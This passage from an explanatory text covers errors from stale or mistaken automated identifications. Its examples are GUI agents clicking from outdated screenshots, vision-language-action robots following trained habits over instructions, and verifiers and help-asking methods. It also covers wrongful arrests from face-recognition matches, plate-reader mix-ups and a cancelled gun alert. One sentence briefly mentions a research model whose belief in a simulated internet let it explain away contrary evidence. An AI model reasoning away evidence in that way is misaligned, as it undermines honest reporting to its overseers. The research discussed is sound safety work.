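In the examples so far, the screen stayed still while the model processed the screenshot. Suppose an agent has to delete a newsletter from an inbox where each message has a row 40 pixels high. The newsletter is in the third row, between 280 and 320 pixels from the top, and a contract is in the second. The agent takes a screenshot, and the model correctly outputs a click at 300 pixels.

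While the model is working, a new message arrives at the top and pushes every row down by 40 pixels. The newsletter now lies between 320 and 360, and the contract between 280 and 320. The agent clicks at 300, selects the contract and deletes it. The click would count as correct in a grounding test, because the point lies inside the newsletter's box on the screenshot. The program then shows "1 message deleted", as it would have for the newsletter, so the mistake can be found only by checking which message is gone.

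Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something that was true when the program checked it is no longer true when it acts. The risk grows with the delay. If messages arrive at random, once every two minutes on average, a model that takes five seconds to answer has about a 4% chance of the list moving before each click. If the model answered in a tenth of a second, the chance would be about 0.1%.

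Derek Lilienthal and Sanghyun Hong studied the same problem in 2025 in agents that call software tools instead of clicking. They built a test of 66 tasks in which something the agent had checked, such as a file, could change before the agent used it. Merging the check and the action into one tool call shortened the vulnerable period by 95%. Combining this with rewritten prompts and a monitor for changes reduced the share of runs with the weakness from 12% to 8%. The remaining cases suggest that shortening the gap between two particular steps doesn't help when an agent's plan puts other steps between checking and acting.

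The easiest precaution is for the agent to take a second screenshot just before clicking and compare the area around the target with the first. Comparing the whole screen would raise too many false alarms, because clocks and advertisements change constantly. For example, if an agent is about to click a newsletter in the third row of an inbox and the list shifts, the second screenshot might show a contract's subject line in that row, and the agent could look for the newsletter again. The screen can still change in the short time between the second screenshot and the click.

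Clicking on an element by its identifier instead of its position helps if the identifier stays with the message. If the program calls the rows "row 1", "row 2" and "row 3", the identifier moves to a different message when the list changes, just as the position does. The mail program can fully prevent this error by accepting a command that names the message to delete and its expected subject line, and deleting nothing if the two don't match when the command runs.

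## Robots that pick up the wrong object

A program can compare the position of a click with the button the agent meant to press, but a robot arm produces a stream of small movements that don't show which object it is about to grasp. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn a camera picture and an instruction directly into movements. Since 2025, several research groups have shown that well-known VLAs often fetch the object they learned to fetch in a scene, even when the instruction names a different one.

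### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

In OpenVLA, an openly available model, an image encoder turns the camera picture into lists of numbers, and a small network converts these into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model processes the picture and the instruction together and produces seven numbers, typically three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 steps and picks one step, much as a chatbot picks its next word (Fei, Wang and colleagues, *LIBERO-Plus*, 2025). The arm moves slightly, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Newer models, such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, predict several movements at once.

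Developers train these models on recordings of robots at work (about 970,000 for OpenVLA), then fine-tune them on demonstrations of particular tasks. The model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Suppose the robot picks up a can of soup in every demonstration from one kitchen scene. The picture alone is then enough to predict the movement, so a model that ignores the instruction does as well in training as one that uses it.

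In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) express this with a form of Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

Here a is the action, o is the camera picture, l is the instruction, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the action is given the picture alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If training has made the robot 95% likely to pick up the soup in this scene and 5% likely to pick up the tomato sauce, the words "pick up the tomato sauce" must fit the sauce more than 19 times as well as the soup for the sauce to become the more likely choice. A VLA doesn't calculate these terms separately, but the formula shows how a strong habit can outweigh a clear instruction.

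### Changing the words and nothing else

The usual test for these models is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm does 40 household tasks in four groups. Good models succeed more than 90% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test repeats the training tasks and only slightly shifts where the objects start. In many scenes the instruction names the object the model learned to fetch there, so a high score is weak evidence that the robot follows instructions.

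Some robot models still complete more than half of their test tasks when the instruction is deleted. In tests by Fang and colleagues, deleting it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 69.1% and π0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7%. The rate for π0, an older model, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. In the group of tasks that varies the object, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without. In the "Goal" group, where all ten tasks use the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them, it scored 10.0% without instructions, about what a robot would score by always doing the same task.

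Fei and colleagues found the same for OpenVLA-OFT on the object tasks, but they reported a serious loss on long tasks, where Fang's team saw only a modest one. The two teams may have used differently trained versions of the model. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 paper, π0 still completed about 26% of tasks when every instruction read something like "do something".

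A robot given no instruction has no wrong object to choose, and doing its usual task is arguably a reasonable default. Testing whether an instruction can override that habit requires giving a different instruction in the same scene. When Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both on the table, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recorded runs they examined, the arm still carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the soup when told to fetch the butter.

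LIBERO's tasks allow only some of these swaps. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) counts nine usable alternatives for each scene in the Goal group, five in the Object group and none in the group that tests spatial descriptions. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks that were feasible in LIBERO scenes to get around this limit, and ran each model 50 times on each task.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Completed the trained task instead |
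|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Success on the named tasks was low partly because the models had little or no practice at them. The last column is better evidence that the models mistook the target, since it counts runs in which the arm competently finished a task nobody had asked for.

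The researchers then removed the usual object from the scenes that test spatial descriptions. Averaged over three models, the rate of contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the rate of task completion rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do more of these tasks than their first scores suggested, but the usual object had diverted the arm.

A harder test may not expose this failure. The main LIBERO-Plus benchmark varies seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction, but it doesn't change which object the instruction is about. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6% on that benchmark, compared with the 13.2% in the table.

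### When the object has moved or gone

Zhou and colleagues changed the objects as well as the words. In one scene, they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup but still told the robot arm to pick up the salad dressing. The arm picked up the soup. When they left the bottle's place empty, the arm closed its gripper on air. When they put the bottle back and changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm picked up the salad dressing.

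A VLA that has learned only from demonstrations of completed tasks has no examples of abstaining, so it produces a movement for any input.

The models also relied on where objects usually stood. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator's coordinates, and π0.5 succeeded only up to about 0.4. The arm reached for the old spot, much as Kaplan's philosopher pointed at the wall where his picture of Carnap used to hang. This fault is separate from ignoring the words, and a model can have both. Success fell from over 90% to near zero when the positions or tasks changed, although π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal tasks when objects moved.

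### Ten trials with three cups

All of this evidence comes from simulation except one set of trials, in which Fang and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real Franka robot arm. For most scenes, they gave the model 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two alternatives, then tried each instruction ten times, varying the objects' positions.

One scene had three identical white cups, and all 20 demonstrations showed the middle one being picked up. When told to take the left cup, the arm reached for the middle one in eight of ten trials, and when told to take the right cup, it did so in seven. It did far better with drinks cans, which it could recognise by their labels, whereas the cups differed only in position. After training mostly on Coke, it reached for the Sprite in all ten trials when told to, and for the Fanta in nine.

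Some mistakes did not come from habit. When asked for a can of corn in a bowl, the arm reached for an identical can on a plate about half the time, though its training had favoured a third can on the table. Habit could also make the arm do more than it was told. In a scene where it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often moved both when told to move only the apple.

These trials show that the failure occurs outside simulation, but not how common it is. Eight wrong choices in ten trials would fit a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers also made the training lopsided on purpose, and the rates depend heavily on that choice. In four of the alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two of each. Two demonstrations are easy to add, but it is hard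 to know in advance which instructions people will give.

For instructions that nobody anticipated, Fang's team proposes making the words count for more. The robot computes its next movement twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

Suppose the arm would move 10 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 6 centimetres to the left with one. If ω is 1.5, it moves 4 centimetres to the left. If ω is 3, it moves 2 centimetres to the right. Setting ω too high makes the arm clumsy. The method also has little to exaggerate if the instruction hardly changes the movement. In simulation, the better version of the method raised π0.5's contact with the named object from 30.8% to 46.3%, but raised OpenVLA-OFT's only from 4.7% to 11.3%. On the real arm, it barely helped with the left-hand cup, which the arm reached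 for in three trials instead of two.

### A verifier trained on invented mistakes

In some robots, a model with camera input chooses a written command such as "pick apple" or "navigate to table", and a separate system carries it out. Because the command names the target, a second model can check it before the robot moves.

Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) test a check called VEGAS in *Think Twice, Act Once*. At each step, the agent proposes 16 actions and gives its reasoning for each. A verifier judges every proposal five times, each time reasoning before it answers yes or no, and the agent carries out the proposal with the most yes answers. Running the calls in parallel keeps a step to about eight seconds, up from three.

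Using an off-the-shelf model as the verifier made no useful difference, which fits the tendency of model judges to approve wrong actions. Part of the problem is that collections of robot recordings contain almost no failures to learn from. The researchers therefore gave thousands of successful runs to OpenAI's o3 model and had it write a plausible failed version of each, with a verdict on every action.

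In one invented failure, the agent is told to move a cleanser to a black table but sets out to move a bowl. Its first action, going to the kitchen counter, is marked "yes" because a cleanser might be there too, but picking up the bowl is marked "no". The verifier thus learns to judge whether an action helps with the instruction, not whether the agent's plan is right.

The trained verifier raised the success rate from 65% to 71% on LangR, a set of 800 instructions for simulated household tasks, and from 44% to 49% on EB-ALFRED, which has 300. It also raised the success rate of a model more than 20 times its size from 30% to 38%. In one run, the agent had to move a "sports object" and proposed picking up a sponge, but the verifier rejected that action.

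The verifier did worse on the 50 EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by features such as colour or shape, where success fell from 48% to 41%, a loss of three or four tasks. Singhi and colleagues also trained a verifier without the camera picture. It matched the full version on LangR and came within 1.5 points on EB-ALFRED, probably because its input included the agent's own description of the scene. This suggests the full verifier is largely a shared-source check. If the agent mistakes a bowl for the cleanser and writes "the cleanser is on the counter", a verifier that relies on this sentence will approve.

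The simulators also execute every chosen command correctly, so a gripper never closes on the wrong cup after the right command. VEGAS can catch a robot that chooses the wrong name, but these tests can't show whether it would catch the errors that Fang's team saw.

VEGAS is also limited because it always carries out the highest-rated proposal, even if the verifier gives all 16 low ratings. With o3 as the grader, ten proposals included at least one correct action 89% of the time. In the remaining cases, the agent would do better to stop or ask.

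### Asking which bowl

When an instruction fits two objects, even a perfect verifier can't determine which one was meant. In one EB-ALFRED task, the agent had to put a book on "the large comfortable lounging spot". It chose an armchair, and the verifier marked this as wrong because the correct target in the test was the sofa. In a real living room, the sensible response might be to ask which one the person meant.

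*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists several possible actions and scores each by the probability it assigns to that option in a multiple-choice question. The robot discards options that score below a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

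The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. For example, developers might collect 99 instructions, note the right action for each, and record the score that the model gave to that action. They want the right action to meet the cut-off at least 90% of the time. They multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9 to get 90, then choose the cut-off that the right action meets in 90 of the 99 cases. This is the tenth-lowest recorded score, 0.20 in this example.

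A person tells the robot "Bring me the bowl" when a white bowl and a blue bowl are on the table. The model scores the white bowl 0.52, the blue bowl 0.39, a cup 0.06 and a plate 0.03. Both bowls score above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the person had said "the blue bowl", the blue one might have scored 0.93 and the white one 0.04, and the robot would have fetched the blue bowl without asking.

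| Wanted coverage | Cut-off | "Bring me the bowl" | "Bring me the blue bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.45 | takes the white bowl | takes the blue bowl |
| 90% | 0.20 | asks | takes the blue bowl |
| 99% | 0.03 | asks | asks |

With these invented scores, the robot guesses if the target is low and asks about an already clear instruction if the target is very high.

### What the guarantee covers

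The right action is guaranteed to be among the surviving options at least 90% of the time. If the person then answers correctly, the robot will choose the right action at least that often. This figure is an average over the cases where the robot asks and the cases where it acts alone, so the error rate when it acts alone can be higher than 10%. If the robot asks in half of all cases and all its errors fall in the other half, an overall error rate of 10% means that one in five of the actions it takes without asking is wrong.

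Like SafeGround's limit on wrong clicks, the guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the calibration cases. It no longer applies if a robot calibrated in tidy kitchens works in a cluttered one, or if its developers replace the language model without recalibrating. The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so an unlucky set of 99 can put the cut-off too high.

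The chance of an error grows with every step of a task, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest score that a correct action received at any step.

Finally, the guarantee covers the choice of action, not what the arm does next. Asking the person resolves an ambiguous instruction, but the robot can still pick up the wrong bowl. If the vision system has labelled the white bowl as blue, the person's answer leads to the wrong one. A VLA that ignores instructions may take the usual bowl however clearly the person answers.

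### How many questions are too many

A robot that asks about every cup and spoon would be slower than doing the job by hand. Ren and colleagues chose conformal prediction partly because it keeps the average number of remaining options small while still meeting the target. But the method depends on the model's scores. If the model can't tell clear instructions from ambiguous ones, the robot can reach a 99% target only by asking most of the time.

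Whether a robot should ask which object a person means depends on how bad a mistake would be. If answering takes five seconds and fetching the wrong bowl wastes a minute, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 8% (5 ÷ 60). Guessing between two equally likely bowls wastes 30 seconds on average. If the wrong bowl is metal and the robot is about to put it in a microwave, even a small doubt justifies a question.

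In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested software agents in a game where pairs of players sorted objects into bins on a virtual table. Each player knew only some of the rules for where objects belonged, and sending a message used up a move, as placing an object did. Thirty people played 360 games with versions of an agent that could ask questions, volunteer information, do both or do neither.

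Games with silent agents took about as many moves as games with agents that could do both, so messages saved about as many moves as they took. People found the silent agents more confusing. In games between two agents, some silent agents succeeded more than 81% of the time, largely by guessing, and they made more placements that the game rejected.

Asking questions works well in the game because the partner always knows something useful. A wrong guess also does little harm, since a rejected placement only uses up a move. A household robot's owner may be busy or may not know the answer, but if the robot guesses and pours a drink from the wrong can, nobody can undo the mistake.

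## Police action on automated matches: faces, number plates and a supposed gun

A detective with a photograph of an unknown thief often has nobody who can identify the person, so many police forces search for the face in a database. The search finds people who look like the thief, whether or not the thief is among them, and police in several American cities have arrested the wrong person as a result.

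### How a face search finds a suspect

The detective starts with a probe image, such as a frame from a security camera. The software then runs a one-to-many search, which compares the face with every face in the database, scores each comparison for similarity and ranks the results. An examiner looks through the top candidates and picks one or rejects them all.

A high face recognition score means that two faces look similar, but they may still belong to different people. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives an example of two men in one video. Julio is in the database, and his best match is his own photograph, with a score of 4.498. The other man isn't in the database, but his best match is a photograph of a stranger called Pedro, with the same score.

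The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition software, runs searches in two ways. For uses such as opening a door, it sets a threshold and ignores every candidate that scores below it. For police investigations it sets no threshold, so every search returns candidates, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. If the wanted person isn't in the database, the examiner has to reject the whole list.

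### A small error rate over millions of faces

Even a strict threshold lets look-alikes through when the database is large. Suppose photographs of two different people wrongly match once in a million comparisons, which Biometric Update gives as the default rate in NIST's one-to-one tests. If f is that rate and N is the number of people in the database, a search for somebody who isn't there produces f × N wrong matches on average, and

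P(at least one wrong match) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| People in the database | Average wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

To keep the last figure at 0.3% with 12 million people, the software could make only one wrong match in about four billion comparisons. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, had collected over 30 billion photographs from the internet by 2023 (The Marshall Project, 2023). At that error rate, a search of them would still return seven or eight strangers.

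The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that each comparison is unrelated to the others and that everybody is equally easy to confuse. Relatives resemble one another, and in 2019 NIST found that many one-to-one algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

The chance that the top candidate is the culprit also depends on how often the culprit is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with poor images, the culprit is in the database in half of them, and the software ranks him first in 90% of those. The top candidate is then the culprit in 450 searches, or 45%, and a look-alike in the other 550.

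### What NIST's accuracy figures cover

In NIST's 2023 tests, leading algorithms found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million, according to The New York Times (2025). That figure covers only searches that used good mugshots of people who were in the database. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of the March 2023 results, shows how much accuracy depends on the photograph. The table gives the best result in each test. A false alarm is a search for someone who isn't in the database that returns anyone above the threshold.

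| Photograph searched | Database | Person missed, with false alarms held to 0.3% | Person not ranked first, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 12 million mugshots | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Cheap webcam picture | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Picture from an immigration kiosk | 1.6 million visa photographs | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Side view | 1.6 million mugshots | 5.89% | 5.17% |

Results have improved since, mostly on the harder pictures. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found that one-to-one accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed in three years, although searches of large databases were still improving. Klare, whose company ROC sells face recognition software, suspects that some of the remaining errors come from twins, lookalikes or mislabelled photographs. In August 2026 another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had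 ranked first in most of NIST's test scenarios and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it did not give the error rates.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Shop cameras rarely capture thieves under such good conditions. Hom and colleagues report that in NIST's video tests, the best 2024 algorithms missed 5% of people walking through a concourse and 20% of people in news footage. The 2015 rates were 35% for the concourse and 62% for the news footage. The databases used in these tests were much smaller than a police force's, with 48,000 people for the concourse and 935 for the news footage.

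### Trevis Williams, New York, 2025

In February 2025 a woman told New York police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in the building where she worked. He was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and she thought he weighed about 160 pounds. In April police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds. He spent more than two days in jail, and the court dismissed the case in July.

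Police had run a face search on a still from surveillance video. The unit responsible for these searches found no match, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the public defenders who represented Williams. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match from a different unit, in the Intelligence Division. Legal Aid doesn't know whether the second unit used other photographs or other software. Either way, a result of "no match" from one unit is not a safeguard if the force can keep searching until it gets a name.

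The match report warned that Williams was only a "possible match" and that this was not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed the woman six photographs, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and she picked Williams. A police spokesman told The New York Times that her identification was the grounds for the arrest. He also mentioned Williams's work history at Amazon, because the woman had described the culprit as an Amazon courier.

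The Amazon connection was weak evidence. Williams had worked in an Amazon warehouse during the pandemic, but he said he had started making deliveries on 1 April, seven weeks after the crime. Police never asked Amazon who had been delivering to the building, and the company said it would have cooperated. Asking would have helped distinguish Williams from other possible suspects, because the answer would have depended on the place and time of the crime, not on anyone's face.

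The police could see the difference in height and weight as soon as they met Williams. His lawyers later had phone records analysed, which placed him about 12 miles away. Checking a suspect's face again after a face search is a poor test because the search selects for resemblance. It doesn't select for height or location, so a look-alike would usually fail checks on both.

### Angela Lipps, North Dakota, 2025

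In spring 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo. According to a lawsuit that Angela Lipps filed in September 2026, Fargo police used Clearview's facial recognition to match her to the suspect, then presented the match as a positive identification when they applied for a warrant. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, and she had lost her home and car by the time prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December.

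The complaint lists no confirmation beyond the match. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, no bank employee identified her, and no record placed her in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. Her financial records allegedly showed that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. She also has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report.

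The same article says that police searched with the photograph on one of the fake cards, not with the surveillance footage. A fake card can carry somebody else's picture, so the software could match the photograph correctly and still identify a person who had nothing to do with the theft. Comparing Lipps with the bank's video would have tested both the software's match and the assumption that the card showed the thief.

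West Fargo police reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because no other evidence supported it. The city of Fargo and its police acknowledged investigative errors in March 2026, though CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) reports that the police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit.

### When the contrary evidence changes nothing

In 2023, a face-recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The police officer had better evidence against this match, because Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected that Killinger had accomplices at the state's licensing office.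 A theory like that can explain away any document, much as the research model's belief in a perfect replica of the internet could explain away any sign that the internet was real.

The officer's sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so they could identify him by his fingerprints. Fingerprints are a good check, but the police took them after the arrest that this check should have prevented. In a January 2026 deposition, the officer said that an arrest based on a face match required corroboration and that he had had none.

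Robert Dillon's lawsuit, filed in June 2026, describes a similar failure in Florida. A search of grainy footage flagged him as a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The suspect was allegedly a "regular" there, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his claim that the lead officer omitted evidence in his favour from the warrant application. If so, the judge who approved the warrant could not be an independent check, because everything the judge knew came from the officer.

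### Why a witness is a poor second check

In New York, the witness's identification was less independent of the software than it seemed. She had seen the culprit several times, and no software told her whom to pick, but the search had already selected Williams because his face resembled the culprit's. Both identifications relied on that resemblance, so a stranger whom the software wrongly matches is more likely than most to be wrongly picked by a witness.

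The earlier example of 1,000 searches shows how much this matters. Suppose police show every top candidate to a witness, and witnesses pick 60% of the 450 culprits, or 270. If they picked the 550 wrong candidates only as often as ordinary innocent suspects, say 5% of the time, they would pick about 28 of them, and about 91% of all the people picked would be guilty. If these look-alikes fool witnesses 30% of the time, 165 are picked, and the figure falls to 62%. These rates are invented, but the more often look-alikes fool witnesses, the less likely it is that a person they pick is guilty.

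In 2018, Amanda Bergold and Paul Heaton tested how look-alikes affect photo line-ups. They used face-matching software to choose the fillers, the known-innocent people shown beside the suspect, from databases of 5,000, 25,000 or 125,000 photographs. Larger databases supplied closer look-alikes, and people then picked a filler more often, whether or not the culprit was in the line-up. In a real case, picking a filler does little harm, because police know the witness is wrong. But when a face search, perhaps of a database of millions, finds a look-alike, that person becomes the suspect.

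Choosing fillers who fit the witness's description doesn't solve this. Six men may all have dreadlocks and beards, but only one is there because software found his face the closest to the culprit's. Using the software to find fillers whose faces are equally close would make the line-up fairer, though Bergold and Heaton's results suggest it would also make the real culprit harder to pick out.

In a Detroit case, a face search linked a 2018 watch theft to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor, who picked him. She had not seen the theft, only the shop's video. The probe image for the face search came from the same video, so the line-up was a shared-source check. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

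### How a ranking sways the examiner

The examiner who reviews the candidates is supposed to catch the software's mistakes before a witness sees anyone. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from software that screens passport applications. The volunteers made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

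Ranking the candidates can make an examiner's task harder. In 2012 Itiel Dror and colleagues moved the true match up or down 3,680 lists of fingerprint candidates, then mixed the lists into the normal work of 23 examiners. The position of the true match affected how often the examiners missed it. The examiners also made more false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. The study tested fingerprints rather than faces, but the examiners were experts who believed they were doing real casework, so it is better evidence than most laboratory studies.

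The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which supports Dillon's lawsuit, blames automation bias, arguing that police treat a match as objective or scientific evidence, according to Davis Vanguard's *Federal Lawsuit Challenges Florida Police Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). An experiment published by John Howard and colleagues in 2020 partly supports this. They showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces, some labelled with an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. The labels moved the volunteers' own ratings by a full step on the scale, but it made no difference whether a label was said to come from a computer or a human.

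That result suggests that the harm comes more from seeing an answer first than from special trust in machines. The volunteers still told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but they needed less similarity to accept a pair labelled as the same. Police could therefore shuffle the candidates and hide the scores, at least until the examiner has recorded a decision, although the examiner would still know that the software had selected every face on the list.

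### The case for the searches, and rules on corroboration

Police value these searches because they can produce a name when an investigation has none. New York's force runs thousands a year and calls the technology essential. It says that matches have helped in cases including rape and murder, and that it never makes an arrest based on a match alone. Reader Supported News' *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* describes a 2019 child-abuse investigation in which a search of a suspect's face returned a photograph from a bodybuilding show. The suspect was in the background, and agents used the setting to work out who he was. Defenders can also point out that eyewitnesses make mistakes even when no software is involved.

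No one knows how often a face recognition search leads to a wrongful arrest. Researchers and campaigners had counted at least 16 such arrests in the United States by September 2026, but many cases may never come to light, and New York doesn't tally its successes and failures. The solved cases show that a search can produce a valuable lead, and most critics of the arrests accept this. The ACLU goes further and wants to ban police from using the technology.

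Detroit accepted the most specific rules when it settled with Robert Williams in June 2024. Its police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. Before they put a matched person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and review every case since 2017 in which police had used a face search to get an arrest warrant.

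Police in Indiana have a similar rule, and The New York Times gives fingerprints, DNA and phone data as examples of what counts as other evidence. New York has no such rule. Under Detroit's rule, New York detectives would have had to call Amazon or find some other link before showing Trevis Williams's photograph to the victim. In some cases no other evidence exists, so the rule will prevent police from acting on a correct match. West Fargo's police accepted that drawback when they chose not to act on the match to Lipps.

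A general instruction to treat a match as a lead is weaker, because it doesn't specify what other evidence is needed, and it's easy to ignore. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, allegedly on a face match alone. Osorio later showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability.

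### The right characters on the wrong vehicle

Automatic plate readers photograph passing cars, turn the plates into text and compare the text with a list of stolen vehicles. A plate seems a safer cue than a face because each state issues a given plate to only one vehicle at a time, but two states can issue the same characters. If the comparison ignores the state, any plate on the list could match a different vehicle from another state.

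In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was out with four girls aged 6 to 17. Officers drew their guns, made the children lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed two of them. An alert had matched the characters on her plate with those of a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, and Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million.

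Rereading the plate would not have helped, because the characters did match. The officers could have caught the mistake by comparing the state and vehicle type in the stolen-vehicle record with those of the vehicle in front of them. Police said an earlier theft may have added to the confusion, since Gilliam's own car had been stolen that year and police had recovered it. A report of that theft could have seemed to confirm the alert, although it was out of date and unrelated to the vehicle in the alert.

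The simplest remedy is for the software to compare the state and vehicle type as well as the plate number, and to show the officer any mismatch. Cameras read the state's name less reliably than the larger characters of the number, so the officer still has to look at the plate. This takes seconds, and an officer following an SUV usually has time to do it.

### A cancelled alarm that still brought the police

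On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system called Omnilert, which scans the school district's camera footage for guns, flagged him. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp packet, he told The Baltimore Banner.

The human check had worked. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

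| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, The Baltimore Banner reports. Most received it for information only. The principal was one of these, and she didn't see the cancellation, according to WMAR. She acted on an alert that had been out of date for 11 minutes. An AI agent makes the same kind of mistake when it chooses where to click from an old screenshot.

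The alert also gained authority as people passed it on. It began as a request for somebody to look at a picture, but it reached the patrol officers as a report from the school's own police officer of a person with a weapon. They could not tell from that wording that the only source was a camera, or that a colleague in their department had already helped to dismiss the alert.

Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture. The company and the school district both said the technology had worked properly, which is fair in the sense that the software is meant to flag possible guns for people to judge. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. With so many false or harmless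 alerts, the system is safe only if nobody acts on an alert before it is reviewed or after a reviewer has cancelled it.

The police defended their response, and officers could not have known from the call that the reported weapon was a snack. School officials ordered retraining. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that school staff and police train on the procedure twice a year. Training helps only if people remember the procedure under pressure. It would be more reliable to alert the principal only after the reviewers had confirmed a threat, or to require the school's officer to check the alert's current status before calling the precinct.

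## Air strikes on the wrong building: Belgrade 1999, Kunduz 2015 and Minab 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. According to US officials, the school was hit because a military record was about ten years out of date. Outdated information also sent police rushing to a school in Baltimore County, where an alert was a few minutes out of date.

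The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility or published its investigation. Outsiders know about the school mainly from satellite pictures, video and interviews. Accounts of the decision to attack it are less certain because they come almost entirely from unnamed officials.

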